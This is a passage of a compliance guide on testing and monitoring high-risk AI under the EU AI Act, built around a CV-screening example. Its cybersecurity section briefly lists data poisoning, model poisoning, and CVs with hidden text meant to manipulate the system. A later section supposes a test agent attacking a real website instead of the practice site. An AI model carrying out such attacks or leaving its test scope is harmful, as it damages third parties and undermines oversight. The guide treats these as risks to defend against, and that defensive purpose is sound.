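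Under the guide, the test computers should also have the same memory, speed and numerical precision as those in use, since rounding alone can alter results. If an employer installs the screener on an old server, two applicants with nearly equal scores could swap places in the ranking. If identical equipment is not possible, the provider should set separate conditions for each environment and tell customers the minimum they need.

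Systems that keep learning after release also need a test for feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 15 obliges providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops. If the screener will learn from recruiters who mostly see the people it ranked highly, the company can simulate several rounds of retraining before release and check whether the shortlists become narrower.

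### Cybersecurity

Robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in an analysis of Article 15. In the Act, robustness concerns errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns unauthorised people who try to exploit the system. Article 15(5) mentions several attacks specific to AI, and the screener is open to most of them:

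- Data poisoning corrupts the training data. Someone with access to a customer's account could mark hundreds of weak applicants from one training college as successful.
- Model poisoning hides a fault in a component that the provider obtained already trained.
- Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with invisible text.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information that the system should protect, for example another applicant's address.

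AESIA lists the recommended checks in its quality management guide. Static scanning tools look for weaknesses in the source code, and dynamic ones probe the running application. Since only the dynamic tools run the system, a provider can sensibly record static scans as examination and dynamic ones as tests. The team also compares its software with public lists of known vulnerabilities. Penetration testers then try to break in, using ordinary techniques and attacks on the AI itself, and red/blue exercises also check the defenders. The Act doesn't require any of these techniques by name, but a provider that used none of them would struggle to show that its system is resilient.

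Under the Omnibus, authorities must treat a system as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions there. This does not extend to the requirements for accuracy or robustness.

### Testing a model from another supplier

Many providers will build on a model they did not train. The CV company might rent a large language model and add its own instructions and ranking software. It is still the provider of the screener, so it has to test the complete system even though it can't inspect the model's training data.

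The company can do a lot of testing through the ordinary interface by running its own labelled job applications through the system, preferably recent ones that the supplier is unlikely to have used in training. It should send each application several times, because language models often give different answers to the same input. Fixing the model version in the contract prevents an unannounced update from invalidating the results. If the supplier won't agree to that, the company can keep a set of 100 applications and run them every morning to detect changes. The supplier's general benchmark scores are useful for choosing between models, but they don't show how well the finished product ranks bookkeepers.

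The provider needs the supplier's help to answer some questions. Article 25(4) requires them to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers that make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Article 25(2) applies when one company takes over the role of provider from another. A company can become the new provider by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus specifies that the first provider must then give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

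However, the first provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Any supplier of general office software can include this restriction in its terms. A company that builds a CV screener on that software would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the access it needs to fulfil them, so it should read the terms before starting development.

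### Final validation

Under Article 9(6), the final check has to cover all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including accuracy, automatic logs, clear instructions and human oversight. Some of these need their own test. Article 14, for example, requires a design that lets people override or stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

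The CV company could give ten recruiters 40 rankings each from vacancies that have already closed, with four deliberate mistakes in each set. If the recruiters correct only 12 of the 40 mistakes, their oversight isn't effective, even though the override button works. The company might then change how the screen presents the ranking and repeat the test with other recruiters.

Before release, the provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and complete the technical documentation. Clause 8.4 of draft EN 18286 ties validation to the instructions for use, so the recruiters should work from the manual that customers will get, without a developer explaining it. The Omnibus lets small and mid-sized firms use a simplified form for the documentation. It also lets small firms without partner or linked enterprises simplify parts of their quality management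 system, though the Commission still has to specify which.

It is sensible to hold a release meeting, though neither Article 9 nor the draft clause requires one. *Statistical accuracy*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends "decision gate" reviews, at which people assess the test results before the system goes live, and asks senior management to sign them off. This advice has no force under the AI Act. Its main benefit is that somebody with authority has to look at a failed test before customers see the product.

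If the system fails, the company can improve it, narrow its intended purpose or abandon the release. An improved system needs new testing data, because a team that fixes the errors it found in a test set has started to tune the system to that set. The ICO likewise advises testing a retrained system on new data to confirm the result.

### Trials in real conditions

Past applications can't show everything, so a provider may want to test the system on live vacancies. The Act normally exempts research and testing before release, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from that exemption. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* covers temporary testing for the intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Such a trial doesn't count as release if it meets the conditions of Article 57, on sandboxes, or Article 60. A company that calls its first sale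 a "pilot" without meeting those conditions therefore risks having released an unassessed product.

The table sets out the main conditions of Article 60 in the order in which the CV company would meet them.

| Step | Condition | For the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Send the market surveillance authority a plan covering aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring | Three employers in Spain, up to 1,500 applicants, eight weeks |
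| Approval | Wait for approval; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law excludes this | Start at least a month after sending the plan |
| Registration | Register the trial and obtain an EU-wide number | Put the number on the consent form |
| Agreement | Inform participating deployers and agree on roles | Sign an agreement with each employer |
| Consent | Obtain free and informed consent, which people may withdraw without giving a reason | Offer applicants an ordinary human review instead |
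| Oversight | Have qualified people supervise the trial | Train a recruiter at each employer |
| Reversibility | Make sure people can reverse and disregard the system's outputs | Send no rejection until a recruiter has decided |
| Time limit | Stop when the trial has met its aims, and within six months; one six-month extension is possible | Finish after eight weeks |

The provider must also have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU, safeguard data that it sends abroad and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must report serious incidents and suspend or end the trial if it can't reduce the danger immediately. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The provider is liable for damage under the ordinary rules.

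Consent is the hardest condition to meet when testing recruitment systems. An applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse, even if the form says that refusal has no consequences. Those who refuse may also differ from those who agree. If older applicants opt out more often, the trial will include too few of them, and its error rate will be weak evidence of how the system treats them. The company can compare the ages of the two groups, but it will still lack results for those who refused.

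Reversibility is difficult for a similar reason. A ranking can be reversed quickly, but its effects may be impossible to undo once the employer has hired somebody else. The safest design is a shadow trial, in which recruiters decide first and the company then compares their decisions with the system's. This protects applicants well, but it can't show how recruiters behave when they see the ranking, so the company would still need the exercise with closed vacancies.

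### Products, vehicles and sandboxes

Until 2026, Article 60 covered only Annex III systems. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but the testing rules in product law still apply. A manufacturer of a tumour detector may therefore have to comply with both sets of rules.

Section B of Annex I covers products such as cars and aircraft, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. For these products, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world trials. A state that permits them must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it and require a plan agreed with the competent authority. Most of the Article 60 conditions apply, including consent and the time limit. Article 60a leaves out the condition on reversing the system's outputs, presumably because some outputs, such as emergency braking, cannot be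 reversed.

In a regulatory sandbox, the supervised alternative, a provider agrees a plan with an authority and then develops, trains, tests or validates its system for a limited time under that authority's supervision. Each member state must have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with others. Entry is free for small firms apart from exceptional costs, and applicants should get a decision within three months. A sandbox plan can include a real-world trial. According to the text of Article 76 on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the authority may then waive the time limit and the condition on protecting vulnerable participants. The second waiver is surprising, and an authority would need a good reason to grant it.

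The CV company would gain advice and perhaps some confidence before it assesses its own system, but not much freedom with data. Article 59 lets sandbox participants re-use personal data collected for other purposes, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, energy or public services, and private recruitment isn't one of those areas.

### Keeping tests away from outsiders

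Laboratory tests can affect the outside world too. Suppose a provider tests whether an AI agent can find security flaws in a practice website, using a computer with an open internet connection. If the agent attacks a real website instead, it harms an owner who never agreed to take part. Telling the agent to stay on the practice site is weak protection, because the provider doesn't yet know how reliably the agent follows instructions.

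Tests are safer when they limit what the system can reach. Even a system with limited capabilities, such as a CV screener, can cause trouble. If the team copies the live system to a test server and forgets to disconnect the email function, a stress test with 2,000 old applications could send 2,000 people a second rejection. The ICO lists separate test environments as one option, but a provider should treat them as essential for any system that can send messages, change records or use the internet.

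### A test plan for the CV screener

The following plan is for a screener that ranks applicants for office jobs. The company has 20,000 past applications and has sealed 3,000 of them as testing data. The company chose the numerical limits itself.

| Stage | Check | Passes if | Law or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Write down the purpose, risks, metrics and limits | Every risk has a requirement and a planned check | Risk analysis required; metrics required before testing |
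| Before development | Examine the past applications for origin, labels, gaps and bias | The company has corrected each serious gap or narrowed the purpose | Required |
| Development: accuracy | Run automated tests on each version and compare it with a keyword counter | At most 5% of decisions are wrong, the system misses at most 10% of suitable applicants, and it beats the counter | Method advised |
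| Development: robustness | Test 300 reworded CVs and 200 pairs that differ only in a career break | At most 2% of decisions change in each test | Robustness required; method advised |
| Development: cybersecurity | Scan the code, attempt a break-in and test 50 CVs with hidden text | No serious weakness remains and no altered CV rises | Resilience required; method advised |
| Final validation | Run the sealed applications once; have ten recruiters use the manual and look for 40 planted mistakes | The accuracy limits hold and recruiters correct at least 32 mistakes | Testing required; recruiter exercise advised |
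| Optional trial | Run a shadow trial with three employers for eight weeks | The accuracy limits hold and no output affects an applicant | Trial optional; Article 60 conditions required |
| Release | Management reviews the results, the remaining risks and the documentation | No failed check is open and the remaining risk is acceptable | Risk judgement and documentation required; meeting advised |

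## Monitoring after release

The test plan above measures the screener on applications the company already had. After release, the applicants, jobs and employers change while the software stays the same. Article 15 of the European Commission's text requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life cycle, so a system that passes in March must still meet its limits in November.

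### How an unchanged system stops being fit

Engineers use "drift" to mean a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make its results worse.

A change in the mix of inputs can raise the overall error rate even if the system judges each kind of case as well as before. In the earlier example, the screener was wrong on 4% of clerks' applications and 10% of accountants', or 4.6% overall. Suppose the company leaves the system unchanged, but several accountancy firms become customers and accountants' share of applications rises from 10% to 30%. The overall error rate exceeds the declared 5% once accountants send more than one application in six, and it reaches 5.8% when their share is 30%.

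Sometimes the inputs look the same but the correct answer changes, which engineers call concept drift. For example, employers used to want bookkeepers who could enter invoices quickly. Now software enters the invoices, and employers want people who notice its mistakes. The CVs look the same as before, and the AI screening system still ranks them by the old standard.

The system's own decisions can also cause drift. If the screener ranks graduates of one training college low, recruiters interview few of them, and after a while fewer apply. Retraining on the results strengthens this feedback loop, as AESIA warns in its example of a staff promotion system.

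AESIA also advises particular care when the metrics improve although nobody has changed the system. For example, if the screener was often wrong about the training college's graduates, the error rate falls once they stop applying, so the harm to them makes the company's monthly chart look better.

### The provider's duty under Article 72

*Article 72*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the product's lifetime, so only answering complaints is not enough.

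The monitoring data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and logging as well as accuracy. If recruiters corrected 32 of 40 planted mistakes before release but accept every ranking a year later, the CV company has a compliance problem even with an error rate of 4%.

Providers can get the data from deployers or other sources, but they don't have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces and other law enforcement deployers. Where relevant, they must also analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a CV screener now processes many CVs written by chatbots, and an employer's scheduling assistant might offer interviews only to the top ten names, which gives small differences in rank far more weight than the screener's provider intended.

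The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The plan therefore has to exist before release, and the CV company has to include it when assessing its own conformity.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers should have the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. For Annex III systems, the new date is three months before the main duties begin, which leaves enough time to rearrange a plan under new headings but probably not to negotiate data sharing with dozens of employers. The company therefore shouldn't wait for the template.

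On a literal reading, the monitoring duty in Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the duty has little practical effect before December 2027, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check.

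A more serious gap concerns older products. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027 and does not change the design, it has no duty to monitor the system, even though drift affects the very systems that nobody updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

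Makers of medical devices and other products under Section A of Annex I may add the elements the Act requires to an existing monitoring plan, if this gives equivalent protection. Financial institutions have the same choice for systems such as those used in credit scoring. The EU's guidance for medical devices is more specific than Article 72 about timing. According to RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, a manufacturer's plan specifies what to monitor, how often and by which methods, and the manufacturer should start writing it during product development.

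### What deployers must do

Deployers see the system at work, so the provider depends on them for much of its data. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. What the provider learns therefore depends heavily on what those instructions ask for. The CV company will receive only a few complaints if it asks employers to "report any problems", but it will have data to analyse if it asks them to export their corrections and interview decisions every month.

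The draft of EN 18286 by CEN/CLC JTC 21 covers cases where a provider can't detect faults without the deployer, for example because an employer runs the screener on its own server. The instructions must then include monitoring requirements if these are needed to reduce risk. The provider must also consider recommending tools and specifying what skills the people doing the monitoring need.

A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The introduction to AESIA's monitoring guide (2025) links suspension to cases where the deployer can't reach the provider. The Act contains no such condition, so an employer should stop using the screener whether or not it can reach the provider.

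Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides differently. This minimum is short for recruitment, because an employer may not know whether a new bookkeeper is doing the job well until the first annual review. By then, it may have deleted the record of how the screener ranked the other applicants. The company can ask for longer retention in its contracts, within the limits of data protection law.

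### Deciding in advance what triggers correction

Article 72 doesn't specify how bad a result must be before the provider has to act. Clause 9.4 of draft EN 18286 sets no number either, but it requires the provider to define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The left-hand column lists the draft's categories, and the right-hand column gives rules the CV company might choose.

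| Kind of breach | Possible rule for the CV screener |
|---|---|
| A single event | A CV with hidden text rises in the ranking |
| Several events within a set period | Three employers report the same kind of wrong rejection within a month |
| A deviation or shift over time | The error rate in the re-checks rises four months in a row |
| A result outside the tolerance | Reviewers find more than 16 errors in the month's 200 re-checks |

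The last limit is higher than the 10 errors expected at a 5% error rate because the error count in such a small sample varies by chance. The rule on rising error rates partly compensates for this higher limit, since it can catch a slow decline in performance that never pushes the count over the limit.

A breach starts the corrective procedure in clause 9.6. The provider contains the problem, deals with its consequences, works out its extent, finds and corrects the cause, and later reviews whether the correction worked. If the screener has been rejecting good accountants, the company might switch off ranking for accountancy jobs, ask employers to reread recent rejections, and then retrain the model. The retrained model needs a new conformity assessment if the change is a substantial modification.

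Providers must also report some findings to the authorities. The draft gives them at most 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a provider whose monthly re-check reveals discrimination against older applicants might have to report the problem as well as fix it.

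The draft requires monitoring to continue until the system is no longer in use, with effort proportionate to the risk that remains after the provider's safety measures. It also calls for feedback from the people affected. For the CV company, those people are mostly rejected applicants, who aren't its customers and may not know that the company exists.

### AESIA's monitoring guide

The guide, no. 13 in the Spanish series, is non-binding. It predates the Omnibus and so still mentions the binding template, but its technical advice doesn't depend on that. In the setup AESIA describes, the AI system records certain figures, a collector sends them to a database, and software alerts the supervisors when a figure leaves its normal range. Supervisors also need a screen for exploring the records.

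AESIA distinguishes an indicator from mere data. An indicator has an acceptable range and an explanation of what leaving that range means. In one example, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. The jump alone justifies an alert, whether or not any prediction is wrong.

This sort of continuous monitoring is suited to detecting sudden faults. AESIA recommends separate periodic checks for accuracy, since an employer can't tell on the day of a promotion whether it promoted the right person. Providers should keep the history of these checks, because a downward trend is a warning even when every result is well above the minimum, as when accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2% against a minimum of 98%.

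The monitoring software can fail too. If the collector crashes, the database receives no errors, which looks the same as a month without errors. AESIA therefore recommends testing the components separately and together, and having the software send regular messages that everything is normal, so that supervisors notice when the messages stop.

For each monitoring task, the guide calls for providers to document the purpose, the interval, the person responsible and how the result is recorded. This documentation would also cover much of what Article 17(1)(d) requires after release, because the provider would have to write down how often each task is done.

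The numerical ranges in the guide are illustrations, and some would work poorly as alert thresholds. One example accepts an average input length between 1 and 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for a system whose current average is 6.8, so the average could grow more than tenfold without an alert. The CV company should base its ranges on its own test results and the normal variation between months.

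In another example, the ethnic make-up of the employees that the promotion system assesses shifts after a few months, which triggers an alert. The team finds that the system had learned from historical data to promote some groups less often, corrects the bias and keeps monitoring. This alert would not have gone out if the make-up of the workforce had stayed the same, but the fault was in the data from the start, and an examination before development could have found it.

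### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct answers. A spam filter's users supply them within minutes, but the provider of a CV-screening system waits months for some of them and never receives most.

Suppose the screener shortlists 350 of 2,000 applicants in a month and employers hire 40. A year later, the employers have a fair idea of how well those 40 people do their jobs. They know only how the other applicants they interviewed performed in the interview. They will never know how well the 1,650 rejected applicants would have done, because those people never did the job.

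Employers' feedback misses wrong rejections much more than wrong shortlistings. If the month's 100 errors consist of 40 unsuitable people shortlisted and 60 suitable people rejected, interviewers will notice many of the 40 and none of the 60. If drift then doubles the wrong rejections to 120, the true error rate rises from 5% to 8%, but the employers' feedback stays the same.

Proxy signals are the easiest substitute for outcomes. The company can count how often recruiters overrule the ranking, how many shortlisted people get an offer, how many new employees stay beyond probation, and how many applicants complain. Each of these depends on something besides the screener's quality. Recruiters may overrule the ranking less often because the system has improved or because they have stopped reading the CVs. Probation results cover only people whom the screener ranked highly and an interviewer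 approved. Complaints are rare because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the decision was wrong or the competition was strong.

If the company draws the 200 monthly re-checks at random from all 2,000 applications, about 165 will be rejections. Reviewers should decide before they see the screener's answer, or they will tend to agree with it. Even then, the re-checks measure only agreement with a reviewer, and a reviewer who works from last year's job requirements will repeat the screener's mistake about bookkeepers. The sample will also include only about four of the 40 care-home applications received each month, too few to show that the system gets 40% of such applications wrong.

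AESIA recommends a control sample for this problem. In its promotion example, the employer continues to assess some staff by the old manual procedure and compares the results with what the system would have decided. An employer using the screener could fill one vacancy in twenty without it, while the company runs the system silently on the same applications. Some people the screener would have rejected then get interviews and even jobs, and no other method here would provide those outcomes. Because the screener didn't choose who was in the control sample, retraining on it also helps to break the feedback loop.

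However, the control sample still contains no job results for people the recruiters reject. An employer could also interview a random selection of the applicants the screener rejected. With 60 suitable people among 1,650, it would need about 28 interviews to find one. Few customers would agree to that for a product they bought to save time, and the provider cannot require it unless the contract allows it.

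The company can check input statistics without knowing any outcomes. It can compare this month's applications with its training data by occupation, length, language and file type, and get the results the same day. This would reveal the growing share of accountants long before anybody measured the errors. It would miss the bookkeepers, whose CVs haven't changed. It would also produce false alarms, for example each summer when graduates start applying. A shift in the inputs is a reason to re-check more applications from the affected group, but it isn't enough on its own to justify retraining.

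### Evidence from systems in use

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where outcomes are easier to obtain than in recruitment. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert setting the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis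 and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did worse than chance in at least one of them. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on data from their own patients.

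That version did better in a much larger study by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after the new version went live and ran the old one silently alongside it. Across the health systems, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

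The first model may have been equally weak at Michigan on its first day, so none of this proves drift. If it was, a local test before use would have exposed the weakness. The case is better evidence that a developer's figures may not hold at a customer's site, and that years can pass before anyone outside finds out. It is also a reason to report results separately for each deployer. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. An average over all the CV company's customers could hide differences like these.

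The 2026 study also had the outcome problem. It identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, the model may therefore have helped to confirm its own predictions, and untreated patients weren't counted as cases. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced. Hospitals also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model couldn't score them reliably. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so monitoring should count both the cases a system gets wrong and those it can't handle.

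Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then measured their errors on later data without retraining (*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, 2022). Performance deteriorated in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a year of stable results is weak evidence that the next year will be stable. The 91% figure doesn't show that deterioration is usually serious, nor does it give the chance that a particular CV screener will exceed its limit.

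A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that, of 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, 60 had been recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in all. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that faults missed in testing before release were a bigger problem than ageing. However, early recalls are somewhat over-represented because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Recalls also include only the faults that somebody noticed, so the other 890 devices may be sound or may have had less scrutiny.

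Many hospitals don't check for themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated it for bias. The figures are self-reported and a single evaluation would have counted, so the share that monitors continuously is presumably lower. An employer with one HR manager lacks the statisticians and detailed outcome records that hospitals have, so the CV company can't expect its customers to discover drift for it.

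## How often checks must be repeated

Since the CV-screening company has to discover drift itself, it must decide how often to look, and Article 17(1)(d) makes that decision binding.

### What "frequency" commits a provider to

The provider chooses how often to run its checks under point (d), but must then keep to that frequency. Article 17 requires a quality management system that is in place and ensures compliance, and a test scheduled monthly but run only twice a year is not in place. Where a notified body has approved the quality management system, Annex VII explicitly requires the provider to continue to implement and maintain it, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act.

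The draft standard and the Spanish guide both leave the frequency of checks open. In the 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN/CLC JTC 21 requires the provider to "determine the frequency of validation" and to evaluate the risks in light of the results. AESIA's guide gives no interval in its section on point (d) and advises only that the scope of testing should be proportionate to the risk and design of the system.

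The provider's choice of frequency has limits. Checking a CV screener once every ten years would count as a frequency, but it could hardly ensure that the system performs consistently throughout its life, as Article 15 requires. The text gives little guidance on choosing an interval between a month and a year, and a supervisor who disputed the provider's choice would have to argue from the risks of the particular system.

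Under this arrangement, a company that promises weekly checks but carries them out monthly is in breach of its own procedures. A competitor that promises quarterly checks and carries them out is not, although it tests only a third as often. A provider is therefore wise to promise a minimum that it can meet even when staff are on holiday, and to test more often when it can. For the same reason, an inspector should ask why the minimum is high enough as well as whether the company met it.

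The frequency of checks can be tied to events instead of a fixed number of days. A rule that requires testing before every release is workable because anyone can compare the list of releases with the list of tests. But it can't be the only rule, because a company that released nothing for two years would run no checks in that time.

Customers will see part of the schedule, because Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions for use to describe any necessary maintenance, including software updates, and its frequency. If the screener needs new training data every quarter to stay accurate, the employer should be able to read that in the instructions.

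### The timings in the Act

Other provisions of the Act contain some deadlines and triggers, but few include a number, and those that do are of no use to a company that sells recruitment software.

| Provision | Timing | CV screener? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8), testing | Before release in any event, and during development as appropriate | Yes |
| Article 9(2), risk management | "Regular" review and updating throughout the life cycle | Yes |
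| Article 72, monitoring | Throughout the system's lifetime | Yes |
| Article 43(4), conformity assessment | Again after each substantial modification | Yes, by the company itself |
| Annex VII, audits by a notified body | "Periodic" | No |
| Article 44, certificates | Expire after at most four years (Annex III) or five (Annex I) | No |

A notified body that has approved a provider's quality management system must audit the provider periodically to make sure that it still applies that system. The provider must give the auditors access to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems. The auditors write a report and may run additional tests. Annex VII doesn't define "periodic", so the notified body sets the interval. The Omnibus extended these audits to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, to which the original Act had applied only the rules on examining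 technical documentation.

Certificates have a firmer limit. If a notified body certifies a face-recognition system in March 2028, the certificate expires by March 2032, and the provider can extend it only after a re-assessment. Software needs testing far more often than every four years. The limit is meant to force someone outside the company to re-examine the system even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

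A provider with an approved quality management system also has less freedom to change its testing schedule. Under Annex VII, it must tell the notified body about any intended change to that system, such as moving a test from monthly to quarterly, and the body decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

None of this applies to the CV company, which assesses itself and so never receives a certificate that could expire. If it doesn't modify the screener, it can lawfully keep selling it for years after one assessment, and its only fixed schedule for repeating checks is the frequency it chose under point (d). The Commission can change this under Article 43(6), which lets it move systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the notified-body procedure after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

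### Substantial modification

A substantial modification is the only event after release that always requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose. The new assessment is required even if only the current customer will use the modified version.

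"Affects" is the difficult word. If it covers any effect at all, almost every retraining counts, because the error rate will move from, say, 4.8% to 4.6%. It is more sensible to ask whether the change casts doubt on the conclusion of the last assessment. Some cases from the CV company show how this would work:

- The company repairs the program that drops the right-hand column of two-column CVs. The repair restores the behaviour that the company had assessed, so it is probably not substantial.
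- The company replaces its language model with one from another supplier. It had not planned this, and the old results say little about the new model's accuracy or resistance to hidden text. This is very likely substantial.
- The company adds features for care-home vacancies to a product for office jobs. That modifies the intended purpose, so it is substantial even if the error rate stays the same.
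- Accountants' share of applications rises from 10% to 30%. Nobody has changed the system, so there is no modification at all, although the error rate now exceeds the declared 5%.

Drift matters most for the schedule of checks. However severe it is, it can never trigger a new assessment under Article 43(4), because the definition of "substantial modification" requires a change to the system. The provider must still correct a system that no longer complies, but it will find out only through its own checks.

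Who decides whether a change is substantial depends on the procedure. When a notified body is involved, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The CV company makes the decision itself and has an interest in finding its changes minor, so it should record the decision and its reasons before each release.

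Changes that aren't substantial still need checks. The draft standard requires providers to complete validation before release, including for "modifications that are not substantial modifications". AESIA recommends that each change undergo the same types of quality control as the whole system, with records to show that accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity have stayed within their limits. The same types of control need not involve the same amount of work. After correcting a spelling mistake in the menu, for example, the company can run its automated tests in an hour without involving the ten recruiters.

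### Calendar, events and continuous checks

Providers can run a check on set dates, in response to particular events or continuously. Each approach misses different problems.

Checking on a fixed schedule is the only one of these approaches that catches slow changes in an unmodified system without relying on someone to notice a signal. It is also the easiest to audit, because a missed check is obvious. However, faults can go undetected between checks. If a fault appears on 2 January and the next quarterly check is on 1 April, the screener processes about 6,000 applications in between. The schedule also stays the same whatever happens, so the company may test an unchanged system in March and then release a new version in April without testing it.

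Event-based rules focus checks where something has happened, such as a new version, a complaint, a serious incident or a result that crosses a limit (for example, more than 16 errors in the 200 monthly re-checks). The draft from CEN/CLC JTC 21 includes one such rule, which requires an extra review of the quality management system if the investigation of a serious incident finds that system inadequate. But a trigger works only if somebody detects the event, and a supplier may update a rented language model overnight without telling anyone. The provider also defines the triggers, and one that requires ten identical complaints from employers may never lead to a check.

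Continuous checks shorten the delay to hours, but software that tracks inputs can't detect a wrong rejection. The word "continuous" also creates a legal difficulty, because it is easy to write in a procedure and hard to disprove. The company should state how often the software calculates each figure and how often a person reads it, since a check is not continuous in any useful sense if nobody opens the dashboard between June and September.

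A sound schedule combines continuous checks on inputs, tests at every change, and reviews at fixed intervals for everything that needs human judgement. The fixed reviews also serve as a backstop when the other checks fail to trigger.

### Changes planned in advance

The Act lets providers assess some changes before making them, so not every retraining requires a new conformity assessment. If every retraining did, providers would have a reason to retrain less often and let their systems become outdated.

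Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to mention these changes too. It isn't clear that the CV company qualifies, because its screener doesn't learn while in use. Instead, its engineers retrain the model every quarter and ship a new version. However, the general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, for any kind of system. The draft standard's rules on pre-determined changes can also apply to continuous learning "and other situations". The company can reasonably rely on this broader reading, though a supervisor might read the law more narrowly.

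According to the draft, the technical documentation for such changes can include:

- a description of the changes and their expected effect on performance, with a way to identify each version;
- a step-by-step procedure, including the data, the test methods and the limits for accepting a result;
- an assessment of the impact, including new risks and the cumulative effect of all the planned changes.

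This closely resembles the predetermined change control plan that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for medical devices. Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and include an impact assessment. The manufacturer submits the plan with its marketing application. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, provided that it follows the protocol. Any other change falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.

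Although the documents are alike, an FDA reviewer reads the plan before it takes effect and can refuse one that is too vague, while the CV company approves its own. The company could write that it will make "any change that improves the system". Every later change would then count as planned, and Article 43(4) would never require a new assessment. A supervisor should disregard such a plan, because the company can't have assessed changes it had not yet thought of.

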